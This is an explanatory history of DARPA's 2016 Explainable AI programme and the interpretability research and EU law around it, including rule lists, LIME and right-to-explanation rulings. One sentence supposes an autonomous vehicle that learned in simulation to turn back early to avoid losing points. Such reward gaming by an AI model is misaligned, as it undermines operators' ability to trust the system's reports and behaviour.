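Gunning moved from cognitive psychology to computer science through the US Air Force. According to Silicon Republic, he had worked on an earlier DARPA project, started in 2003, to build a personal assistant that could learn. One version read all of its user's email and looked up everyone the user was going to meet. SRI International, one of the groups involved, turned a small part of the research into Siri, which Apple then bought. The US Army used other parts in Command Post of the Future, a system that combines several streams of information in one display. Gunning therefore had experience with AI meant for people who knew little about it. He told TechTalks that they had decided early in XAI to focus on such people, and that he was glad to leave tools for developers to others.

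Gunning illustrated the first of the programme's two problem areas with the example of an intelligence analyst. Software searches a mass of data and recommends items to her, and she must decide which ones deserve more time or resources and which ones to report as evidence. The call lists three difficulties. Many of the recommendations are false alarms. The software can get worse as the world changes and no longer matches the data the software learned from, a problem known as model drift, and she has to notice when this happens. She must also work out whether each item supports or contradicts the theory she is investigating.

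Software that sounds accurate can still produce mostly false alarms, as an invented example shows. Suppose the software checks 100,000 lorry journeys, of which ten matter. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. The analyst receives 109 flags, of which 100 are false, and they all look the same to her.

An explanation could help her sort them. It might show that the software flagged one lorry because it had stopped three times beside a military base, and another because a cloud had hidden half the road. She could then drop the second lorry and look harder at the first. A series of explanations might also reveal that the software was still looking for a type of lorry that smugglers had stopped using. And she could weigh a reason like the three stops against her theory, which she couldn't do with a flag alone.

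Explaining the flags would not reduce the hundred false alarms. Gunning made this point in an opinion column in The Washington Times (2018), where he said that "the numbers of false alarms are not changed". Explanations would also not find the tenth journey, which the software had missed. In the call, Gunning wrote that good explanations "would greatly help with all of these tasks". This was a reasonable guess, but he cited no study of analysts to support it, so the programme would have to test it.

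### The operator and the returning vehicle

The other user the call describes is a test pilot or operator who tries out a new autonomous system to decide how and when the military should use it. The system's designers plan for certain conditions, but real missions often differ from these, and commanders will want to use the system for jobs that nobody foresaw. The operator has to judge from a limited number of trials how the system will behave in those cases.

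Gunning described a similar scene in *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an article from the programme's first year in the magazine of AFCEA, a military communications association. An operator sends an unmanned vehicle on a mission, and when it comes back he wants "to do a debrief" to find out why it succeeded, failed or turned around. Lewis Johnson had built Debrief in the 1990s to answer this kind of question about simulated fighter pilots, but those pilots followed hand-written rules, and Gunning expected the new vehicles to learn their policies.

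If an underwater vehicle turns back halfway through a survey, its track on the operator's map doesn't show why, but the right response depends on the reason. If the vehicle correctly predicted that a strong current would drain its battery, the operator can send it again on a calmer day. If it misidentified a shoal of fish as a wall, the operator should keep it out of those waters until engineers have retrained it. If it learned in simulation that turning back early was a safe way to avoid losing points, the operator has reason to doubt it on every long mission. A successful mission can also be misleading, since a vehicle may reach its destination by a method that would fail somewhere else.

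He could find out some of this without explanations, by sending the vehicle out again in different currents and among different fish. The department's 2012 rules for weapons relied on that kind of testing. But trials at sea are slow and expensive, and an operator who does not know why the vehicle turned back may not know which conditions to vary. He could use an explanation to choose what to test next, but he would still need to run the test, because the explanation might be wrong.

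In 2016 this operator mostly did not exist yet. The call described such systems as ones the department was "likely to develop, test, and use". More than two years later, Gunning told TechTalks that vehicles trained through deep learning were "not quite out on the field yet". The Defense Science Board counted more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, 40 per cent of the military's aircraft, but reported that people were operating the vast majority of unmanned systems by remote control. Analysts, according to Gunning, already used AI to keep up with their data but got no reasons from it. About half of the programme's concern was therefore with future problems. That is normal for DARPA, but it meant there was no pool of experienced operators who could say which explanations they had lacked.

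### Who gets the blame

In the interviews, Gunning also gave a reason missing from the call. He told The Washington Times in June 2018 that analysts "have to put their names on recommendations" without always understanding why the software made them. Six months later he told TechTalks about a government analyst who had raised this with him. The software suggested what to investigate, but she had to sign the recommendation that went forward, and if it was wrong, she would be "the one that would be blamed, not the algorithm".

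This is the most vivid account of the military's motive, but it is one unnamed analyst's complaint as Gunning remembered it. According to TechTalks, he met her "early in the program", so they may have spoken after he wrote the call. Her complaint closely matches the call's example of an analyst, but it does not show that concern about blame led DARPA to start the programme.

Blame also raises a different problem from trust. To trust software appropriately, the analyst needs to know how often and in what circumstances it is wrong. In the lorry example, about one flag in twelve is real. If records showed that the figure rose to one in three on clear days, she could plan her time without an explanation of any single flag. But if she signs a report on a lorry that turns out to be delivering bread, her superior will ask why she picked that lorry, and the software's success rate on clear days is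 a poor answer. She needs a reason that applies to this case and that another person will accept.

She could watch the footage herself, find the three stops beside the base, and sign based on what she saw, without relying on the software for a reason. Many people answer for work that starts with a tip they cannot fully explain. Checking for herself is harder when she has 109 flags to review in one afternoon, or when the software has combined too many sources for her to repeat its work. She then depends on its explanation, and her interests may differ from the military's. A plausible explanation could protect her from blame even if it did not describe what the software had done, but the military needs one that helps her reject bad recommendations.

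DARPA set out to measure trust. Gunning told TechTalks that the teams would test people with and without explanations, to see whether the explanations helped them predict the system, do their tasks and get a "more calibrated idea" of when to rely on it. An analyst could do well on all of these tests and still be unable to justify what she had signed.

### What DARPA wrote about warfighters

People sometimes sum up the programme's motive by saying that warfighters could not use systems they could not account for. The word "warfighters" comes from DARPA's programme page, archived in October 2016, which called explainable AI essential if "future warfighters" were to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their machine partners. The call has almost the same sentence but says "users" instead, which better fits the analyst, who may be a civilian at a desk. The programme page's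 wording makes it clearer that DARPA had future use in mind.

To "account for" what a system did can mean explaining it or answering for it, and DARPA wrote only about explaining. Neither the programme page nor the technical part of the call mentions accountability, signatures or blame, and early press coverage does not suggest that readers found those ideas there. Within days of the call, Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* reported that people would not make full use of AI until they trusted that it would not fail. This slightly changes DARPA's meaning, because a user with appropriate trust expects the system to fail sometimes and has some idea when.

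In both texts, DARPA claimed that machines would be less effective if they could not explain their decisions to people. It did not claim that the military could not use them. The analysts Gunning met were already using software that gave them no reasons, and the vehicles that would learn their own policies were not yet in the field.

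## Interpretable models, fairness and European law, 2014 to 2018

Civilian researchers were working on explanation well before DARPA issued its call in August 2016. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) reported that Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications related to the subject from the previous five years. That count includes much loosely related work, but none of it could have come from DARPA's programme, which had not yet started. Some researchers built models that a doctor could read, and others wanted to find out what their own black-box models had learned. From 2014 a growing group, which European lawyers later joined, asked what companies and courts owed to the people they used models to judge.

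### A list of rules for stroke risk

Gunning himself showed audiences a list of rules for estimating the risk of a stroke as an example of an interpretable model. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, had built it for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors already had a simple score for these patients, called CHADS₂. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke or similar event. Its designers calibrated it on 1,733 patients. Letham and colleagues had the records of 12,586, of whom 14 per cent had a stroke within a year of diagnosis, and their program could choose from more than 4,000 drugs and conditions. It learned this list:

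| Check in this order | Risk of stroke within a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and age over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| Transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| Altered state of consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
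| Age 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

A doctor starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits the patient, so the 4.6 per cent for people of 70 or under covers only those who have none of the conditions above it.

The method, called Bayesian rule lists, has four steps:

1. The program searches the records for conditions, alone or in pairs, that are common enough to be useful. In the stroke data it found about 2,200.
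2. It strings a few of them together into a list and scores the list. The score is p(data | list) × p(list), where the first part measures how well the list fits the patients' outcomes and the second is higher for short lists with simple rules.
3. It moves, adds or removes one rule at random and scores the list again, tending to keep changes that raise the score. It does this at least 50,000 times.
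4. From the lists it has visited, it picks a high-scoring one of typical length.

The program calculates the risk on each line as (strokes + 1) / (patients + 2), counting only the patients who reach that line. This is almost exactly the share of those patients who had a stroke.

Letham and colleagues measured accuracy by the chance that a model ranks a patient who had a stroke above one who did not. The list scored 0.756 and CHADS₂ scored 0.721. A random forest, a black-box model that combines the votes of many decision trees, scored 0.774. The program could match the forest by averaging all the lists it had visited, but Letham and colleagues acknowledged that the averaged model was no longer interpretable.

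Letham and colleagues also noted that their lists had the same form as the rules in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Their program learned a list from the records in about 21 minutes, while MYCIN's developers had needed years. Like MYCIN, it left out the reasons behind the rules. A doctor will know from her medical training that the top lines mostly reflect earlier strokes, in order of severity, but the list does not state this. Letham and colleagues called the list as interpretable as CHADS₂ because it was about as long, but they did not test whether doctors understood it.

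### LIME

A rule list replaces a black-box model, whereas Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) keeps the model and explains its outputs one at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* in February 2016, and DARPA's call six months later used both LIME and rule lists as examples. LIME is "model-agnostic", meaning that it works on any model, because it only requires running the model on inputs and observing the outputs.

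A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. Suppose a black-box model gives a loan applicant a 0.90 probability of defaulting. Two facts might matter, that she missed a payment last year and that the loan is large for her income. LIME makes altered copies of her application, replacing one or both facts with ordinary values, and runs the model on each copy. It gives less weight to copies that differ more from the original. In this example, each change halves the weight. LIME then fits a simple model to the results, giving priority to accuracy on the copies with the most weight.

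| Version of the application | Black-box output | Closeness weight | Simple model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her real one | 0.90 | 1 | 0.92 |
| No missed payment | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Smaller loan | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Neither problem | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The best-fitting simple model is:

risk = 0.10 + 0.66 × (missed payment) + 0.16 × (large loan)

where each bracket is 1 if the fact is present and 0 if it is not. The two weights are the explanation. The missed payment counted about four times as much as the size of the loan. The simple model is furthest off, by 0.08, for the copy least like her. If LIME had treated all four versions equally, the error on her real application would have been 0.045 instead of 0.02.

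Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the general method as a choice of the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

In this formula, f is the black-box model, x is the case and πₓ is the closeness weight. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum is over the altered copies. Each copy is written as z in the form the black box uses and as z′ in a form a person can read, with a one for each fact kept and a zero for each fact dropped. The closeness weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the real case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. In the loan example, L is 0.0036, and no other choice of weights and constant gives a lower value.

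The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The loan example has only two facts, so it needs no penalty, but an email may contain hundreds of words. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore capped the number of weights, at ten in most of their experiments, and sampled as many as 15,000 copies for each explanation. LIME deletes words from text and greys out patches of photographs. The patches with the largest weights form a kind of saliency map.

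The best-known experiment with LIME used a deliberately flawed model. The researchers trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, with snow behind every wolf and none behind the huskies, so it learned to distinguish them by the snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

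This is a large change, but every student answered the same questions twice about the same pictures, and no comparison group looked again without explanations. A second look alone may have helped some of them. LIME could also show the model's reliance on snow very easily, since snow fills a patch of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that LIME could not explain a model that labelled sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture and greying out patches does not isolate it.

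In a more realistic experiment, crowd workers with no training in machine learning chose between two models that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The first model scored 94 per cent on the usual test and the second 88.6 per cent, but on a fresh collection of websites the first got only 57.3 per cent right and the second 69 per cent. The first had learned from words such as "Posting", which happened to appear mostly in the headers of the atheists' messages. When they saw explanations of six posts or fewer, the workers were good at picking the second model, even though it had scored lower on the usual test.

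Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether LIME's explanations were accurate by testing it on small models for which they already knew the important words. LIME found more than 90 per cent of them. That is encouraging, but it does not show that LIME is accurate on the black-box models that most need explaining, for which nobody knows the correct explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) later identified sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that a user who sees only a list of weights would not notice.

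LIME also had some military funding. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged money from the Office of Naval Research and from a research centre that DARPA helped to sponsor. By contrast, the stroke list's funders included the US National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, Google and Siemens.

### What interpretability was for

By 2016 researchers were calling many kinds of model interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that it covered several different aims:

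- People want to trust a model, but they may trust a crime forecast to be accurate without trusting it to allow for racial bias in police records.
- Scientists hope to learn what causes a disease, although most models learn only which things occur together.
- Engineers want to know whether a model will still work when conditions change.
- A doctor may want useful information to go with a diagnosis, such as similar past cases.
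- Politicians and journalists want to check that decisions are fair.

Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when the score a model was trained to improve leaves out something they care about. He cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risks. These patients had died less often in the records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken that treatment away. The model's test scores did not reveal this problem because the test patients with asthma had received the same aggressive treatment.

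Zachary Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation. A model can be transparent in one way but not another. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, has parts that seem easy to understand, but nobody can hold thousands of weights in mind at once. A single weight can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes the patient's age.

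Lipton accepted that post hoc explanations could be useful, and pointed out that people's accounts of their own decisions are also post hoc. But he warned that adjusting explanations until users like them may produce ones that are plausible but false. He noted that college admissions officers had used words such as "leadership" to disguise racial discrimination. Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who developed the stroke list, later argued more broadly against relying on post hoc explanations for important decisions.

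Lipton wanted researchers to state which kind of interpretability they meant and to give evidence that they had achieved it. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed how to collect the evidence, in three types of test:

| Type of test | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation |
| Human-grounded | Ordinary people doing a simplified task | People see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output |
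| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A researcher shows that a decision tree has become shorter |

The tests without people are easy to run, but they depend on earlier evidence that the property they measure, such as length, helps. In this scheme, the evidence that the stroke list was interpretable was functionally grounded, the wolf experiment was human-grounded, and neither paper reported an application-grounded test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested comparing a system's explanations with ones that people had written, which is a harder standard than comparing them with no explanation.

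They did not think a system needed explaining if its mistakes did little harm or if engineers had tested it thoroughly in practice, as with software that sorts letters by postcode. They thought explanation was useful when people cannot write down everything they want from a system, as with fairness, or cannot test every situation, as with a self-driving car. They called their proposal urgent and cited new European law as the reason, not DARPA's work.

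### People on the receiving end

In December 2014 a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning met at a machine learning conference in Montreal. It became an annual series, and a separate conference grew out of it in 2018. Its participants asked for explanations on behalf of people who had never chosen to use a model, such as job applicants and defendants. Lipton mentions software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, which gives the judge a score that may lead to the defendant being jailed.

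An accurate model can still be unfair to a defendant, because a model trained on biased data can be accurate by reproducing the bias. Removing race from the data does not solve the problem, because a postcode can reveal a person's race. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, pointed out that the same postcode may also contain legitimate information about whether people repay loans. A law that bans only the use of race itself achieves little, but extending the ban to everything correlated with race may leave no useful data.

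Goodman and Flaxman also showed how a lender could discriminate between groups that were equally likely to repay. In their simulation, everybody had a 95 per cent chance of repaying, and a cautious lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of the model's 95 per cent confidence interval was above 90 per cent. White applicants always got their loans. When non-white people made up less than 30 per cent of the population, the model had too few examples of them to produce a narrow enough interval, and the lender turned them all down.

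They took problems like this as a reason to demand explanations that people could understand. The argument is incomplete, because an auditor could find this bias by comparing approval rates, without explaining any individual decision. But an applicant who is refused can't see the other files, so an explanation may be the only evidence she can get.

### The right to explanation

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and applied it from May 2018. It covers companies anywhere that process the personal data of people in the EU, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Three parts of it bear on explanation:

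- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give her point of view and contest the decision.
- Articles 13 to 15 entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.
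- Recital 71, in the preamble, adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

Goodman and Flaxman claimed in June 2016, two months before DARPA's call, that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would "effectively create a 'right to explanation'". They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs related to the prediction, for instance which inputs mattered most. They asked what hope there was of doing this for a neural network with many layers.

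In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that the law contained no such right. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but are not binding, and Article 22 does not mention explanation. They believed the omission was deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to explanation in the article and the negotiators moved it to the recital.

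Their other argument was about timing. Under Articles 13 and 14, a company has to give people information when it collects their data, before it has made any decision. At that point it can describe how its system works in general but not why it refused a particular person. Article 15 lets people ask later, but Wachter and colleagues read it as covering only the general description too. They called what remained a "right to be informed". They allowed that a court might one day read a right to explanation into the safeguards in Article 22.

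Other lawyers disagreed, and some researchers looked for explanations that would be useful whatever the law required. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) repeated that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and proposed telling people what would have had to change for them to get a different result. In the loan example, the applicant would learn that without the missed payment her risk would have been 0.30. She can use that information without knowing how the model works, so the lender does not have to publish the model.

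The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the final authority on interpreting EU law, later settled much of this. A lender could once have argued that a credit agency decided nothing because it only supplied a score. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score.

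The CJEU ruled on the explanation of automated assessments in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria had refused a woman, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she could not afford it. The firm that made the assessment told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

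On 27 February 2025 the judges held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and the result it reached. A company must provide this even if its system is complicated. Handing over a formula or describing every step is not enough, since most people would not understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual proposal of 2017. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

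Goodman and Flaxman were therefore right about what the law would eventually require, though the judges reached that result by different reasoning. They used the recital to interpret Article 15, without treating the recital itself as binding. Wachter and colleagues had thought Article 15 too narrow to cover individual decisions.

The right still applies only to decisions that count as fully automated. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for some high-risk systems. Its preamble, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 171*, calls for an explanation when someone bases a decision "mainly" on a system's output, so a person's sign-off would not remove the right.

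### Builders, applicants and users

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticises later writers because they "mistakenly subsumed" the older field of interpretable models into XAI. The dates support this criticism. Before DARPA funded any team, researchers could already learn readable models from data and explain individual outputs of unreadable ones, and they were debating how to test the results.

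In the lending example, the engineer who built the model wants to know whether it has learned a spurious cue, like snow, so that she can fix it before anyone relies on it. The applicant wants to know what counted against her and whether it was true. The loan officer sees the 0.90 and must decide whether to believe it, as DARPA's analyst and vehicle operator must with their own systems' output.

Civilian researchers had also considered people who use a model's output to make decisions. The rule list for predicting strokes was meant for doctors, and the first example in the LIME paper is a doctor deciding whether to believe a diagnosis of flu. But participants in the LIME experiments chose between models, repaired them or looked for flaws, which are tasks for people who build models. European law protects the applicant but does not entitle the officer handling the application to an explanation.

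An explanation that is useful to the applicant may not be enough for the officer. If the lender tells the applicant that it rejected her because of a missed payment, and she never missed one, she can contest the decision. The officer can check the payment in her file, but like DARPA's analyst, he also needs the model's error rate on similar cases, which LIME's two weights do not show.

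## How DARPA's 2016 call defined the problem

DARPA built its programme around users who, like the loan officer, have to act on a system's output. In the call of 10 August 2016, Gunning defined the end user as a person who depends on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions and so needs to understand the reasons for them. He presented the plan to would-be applicants the next day and invited questions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), dated 26 August, answers 51 questions, and several decisions that shaped the programme appear only there.

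### Understand, appropriately trust, effectively manage

DARPA wanted "a suite of new or modified machine learning techniques". Together with good ways of explaining the resulting models, these would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning excluded research that would mainly make small improvements to existing practice.

Understanding the software, trusting it appropriately and managing it are different tasks. DARPA's analyst understands a flag if she can tell why the software raised it. She trusts the software appropriately if she acts on its good flags and dismisses the bad ones. Managing mostly concerns later decisions, such as which missions an operator gives a vehicle. The analyst could succeed at the first task and fail at the other two, because she could know that the software flagged a lorry for stopping three times beside a base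 without knowing how often that reason is misleading.

Some later statements of the goal omitted the word "appropriately", although Gunning and Aha still used it in 2019. In its budget book of February 2018, DARPA wrote that people had to "feel confident enough to deploy and use" AI, and that military users had to be able to "understand and trust" its output. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) gave the aim as helping end users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. An explanation that made the analyst trust a poor system less would be a success under the 2016 wording, but a failure if the goal were simply confidence.

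### Models, interfaces and psychology

Gunning divided the research into three challenges: how to produce explainable models, how to design the interface that presents explanations to the user, and what people need psychologically from an explanation. Every team building a system had to take on the first two together, and DARPA told applicants it would weigh them equally. In his slides, Gunning asked each of these teams to include both a machine learning group and a group in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Teams could explain an existing kind of model instead of inventing one, although the call put more emphasis on new models.

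The call's example of an interface was a system that Todd Kulesza and colleagues had published in 2015. It explained a naive Bayes text classifier, a simple model that treats each word as separate evidence for a label. Kulesza's group had written down principles for good explanations, built a prototype from them and tested it. Gunning wanted teams to follow the same steps with much more complex models, and to consider explaining by example or analogy as well as in pictures and words. He also wanted users to be able to question an explanation and get more detail. When an applicant asked whether a one-off explanation would be acceptable, DARPA replied, "Sure, if you can provide the perfect explanation in one turn."

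For the psychology, Gunning cited Tania Lombrozo's research on how explanations help people learn and reason. One team would summarise the existing theories within a year, then turn them into a computational model, a program that predicts how well a given explanation will work. A reliable model would have let developers compare explanations without recruiting people to read them. Gunning noted in his slides that the government evaluator would not evaluate this model. The psychology team would have to check its own predictions against the other teams' test results.

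This was probably the most ambitious item in the call, and its description changed. The February 2018 budget book still listed a computational model for the 2019 financial year, but in the schedule Gunning and Aha published in 2019, the team was developing a "theoretical" model.

### Three technical strategies

Gunning suggested three ways of producing explainable models. He called them illustrations and let teams combine them or propose "something completely different".

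In deep explanation, engineers keep the neural network but build or train it differently so that it produces something a person can read. They might change the training data or the arrangement of the layers. Gunning cited work by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who had made pictures of what each layer of an image network responds to. Other researchers had matched units inside a network to concepts and used those concepts to describe what happened in a video.

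Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues had instead trained a second network to write explanations. In his later slides, Gunning illustrated the approach with a photograph of a downy woodpecker and a sentence that gave the bird's black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown as the reasons for the label. He had noted in the call that a second network could produce explanations "without explicitly identifying" the features inside the first. That saves a lot of work, but it is also a weakness, because the sentence can be true of woodpeckers, and of this photograph, even if the first network recognised the bird by the tree bark behind it.

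The second strategy, interpretable models, replaces the network with something more structured. The call's examples were varied:

- Bayesian rule lists, the method that Letham and colleagues had used to predict strokes
- Bayesian program learning, in which Brenden Lake and colleagues represented a handwritten character as a short program for drawing it
- models of cause and effect
- stochastic grammars, which build a scene or an action out of parts according to rules with probabilities, much as a grammar builds a sentence out of phrases

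Gunning expected such models to be less accurate than deep networks and illustrated this with a chart marked "notional". Other researchers later disputed the assumption.

In model induction, the third strategy, engineers experiment on the original model from outside, without changing it, until they can describe its behaviour with a simpler model. Gunning's example was LIME. He also thought that richer methods might use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of what a system had done. He put that word in quotation marks, perhaps because rationalising a decision usually means giving respectable reasons for it that may not be the real ones.

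A decision tree can belong to either of the last two strategies, depending on whether it makes the decisions itself or only imitates a network that does. According to AFCEA, Gunning acknowledged that a model made by induction might not match the exact algorithm inside the black box.

DARPA accepted that a system might need some background knowledge but wanted to avoid "a manually intensive knowledge engineering effort". That preference is understandable after the years of work that went into MYCIN's rules, but it discouraged William Swartout's remedy for missing reasons, which was to have people write them down.

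### Why "explainable"

Gunning did not give a reason for the programme's name in the call or the slides, and none of the applicants' questions on the answer sheet are about it. The reason usually given, an interest in effective explanations and their psychology, comes from Gunning and Aha three years later.

The name "explainable AI" fits the 2016 plan. A user can read an interpretable model directly if it is small enough, but Gunning's diagram always places an explanation interface between the model and the user. "Interpretable AI" would also have been a poor name because interpretable models were only one of the programme's three strategies.

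The term "explainable" moves the test of success from the model to the user. Letham and colleagues could call their stroke-prediction list interpretable because it had only seven lines. To show that it was explainable in DARPA's sense, they would have had to test whether doctors who used it could predict its output and knew when to doubt it. By the same standard, a model that nobody can read may count as explainable if people do well with its explanations.

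Gunning may also have simply taken the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" from earlier work. The call's reference list includes the 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues and the 2006 paper by Core and colleagues, which both have the phrase in their titles. So he knew of it, although he did not say that he took it from them.

### Lorries, drones and unclassified data

The analyst and the vehicle operator each represented a group of test problems. For the analyst, Gunning wanted software that classified events in video, images and other data, and gave explanations "not obvious in the video alone". His slides show two trucks performing a "loading activity". The analyst can already see the trucks, so an outline around them would add little. She would learn more from a shipping record that linked one of them to an earlier event.

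For the operator, he wanted a simulated vehicle trained by reinforcement learning. Suggested simulators included ArduPilot, software for flying drones. The explanations had to cover decisions that mattered to the mission, such as turning back, rather than how the vehicle adjusted its motors. In the slides, the operator gets the vehicle's explanations in an "after-action review" and then decides which tasks to delegate to it. DARPA also allowed a swarm of vehicles, as long as it acted as a single agent.

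DARPA told applicants that processing time would not be an evaluation criterion. Each system would run on its own team's computers, and the evaluator would reach it through a web page. This was convenient for research, but an analyst with 109 flags to review in an afternoon would care how long each explanation took.

The link with the military was looser than the two examples suggest. In the first phase, when teams chose their own problems, DARPA ranked what it wanted from them:

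1. The problem should be creative, compelling and good at driving research.
2. It should belong to one of the two families, data analysis or autonomy.
3. It should closely match the examples, with multimedia data or a simulated drone.

Proposals could address problems outside defence, such as driverless cars or social media posts. The call's selection criteria ranked scientific and technical merit first and relevance to DARPA's mission second.

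The whole programme was unclassified. DARPA would not accept classified proposals or let teams use classified data in either phase, even with unclassified software. Gunning expected teams to publish freely, encouraged open-source software and left the competition open to foreign organisations. He suggested in his slides that a test problem might grow into an open international competition. This openness made it easier for universities to take part and for outsiders to use the results, but it also kept the programme from using the data that intelligence analysts work with. In 2019 Gunning told TechTalks that later tests might use unclassified satellite video, which would be closer to what analysts use.

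### Five measures of an explanation

Gunning described measuring an explanation's effectiveness as "a research challenge in its own right". His slides gave five measures to start from:

| Measure | What testers would look at |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | How clear and useful users say the explanation is |
| Mental model | Whether users understand single decisions and the whole model, know its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do and how to intervene |
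| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves users' decisions, and how they do on artificial tasks designed to reveal what they have understood |
| Trust | Whether users trust the system appropriately and make appropriate use of it in future |
| Correctability | Whether errors can be identified and corrected, including through further training |

The measures run roughly from easy to hard. Correctability was labelled "extra credit", so Gunning's sixth question, about how the user can correct an error, was optional. He warned in the call that correcting mistakes would be beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

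The entry for trust gives no method for measuring it, and trust is easy to measure badly. Suppose software makes ten recommendations, of which eight are right. One analyst accepts all ten. Another accepts six of the right ones and rejects the other two and both wrong ones. Each makes eight correct decisions, so their task performance is the same. The first analyst would probably score higher for trust on a questionnaire about confidence, although she would have accepted any mistake the software made. To see the difference, testers have to count separately how often people rely on the software when it is right and when it is wrong.

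None of the five measures tests whether the explanation is true of the model. Asking users to predict the model's behaviour can expose some false explanations. If the bird network relies on tree bark but its explanation cites the red crown, a user will wrongly expect it to recognise a woodpecker on a lawn. But this only works if the testers happen to include such an image. In one answer, DARPA wrote that the explanation need not persuade the user that it was correct and should "just provide an understandable rationale for the machine's decision". That discourages explanations designed to persuade, but it leaves open whether the rationale has to be the one the machine used.

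By 2019 the list of measures had changed a little. The table in Gunning and Aha adds "explanation goodness", which is assessed by checking an explanation against criteria drawn up in advance. It also adds accuracy to users' ratings of an explanation, although users who cannot see inside the model are poorly placed to judge accuracy. The table omits correctability, which still appears in a diagram elsewhere in the article.

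Gunning planned to test the systems at three levels of effort. Developers could run automated checks at any time. Perhaps once a month, they could show explanations to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Once a year, people would use the systems on more complex tasks in a more intensive test. DARPA accepted small pilot studies at first but said that larger samples would be important later. Gunning and Aha eventually gave automated checks a smaller role. They wrote that researchers have to run experiments with people because an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps people, though measuring explainability automatically would be convenient.

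There was also a weakness in the comparison that Gunning first proposed. Under the call, the evaluator would compare each new system with an existing machine learning technique and "a basic user interface". If people did better with the new system, the explanations might have helped them, but so might a more accurate model or a better screen layout. Gunning and Aha describe a better design, with four conditions:

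- the new system with explanations
- the new system without them
- the new system with only part of each explanation
- an up-to-date system that does not explain itself

Comparing the first two shows what the explanations contribute, because the model is the same in both.

### The average expert

Several applicants asked who the user was and how much she knew. DARPA answered that she was an expert in her own field but not in AI, and that the second phase would use people of "average expertise". It called differences between users "not critical to the program". The evaluations would not compare levels of expertise, and teams did not need to tailor explanations to the user's level.

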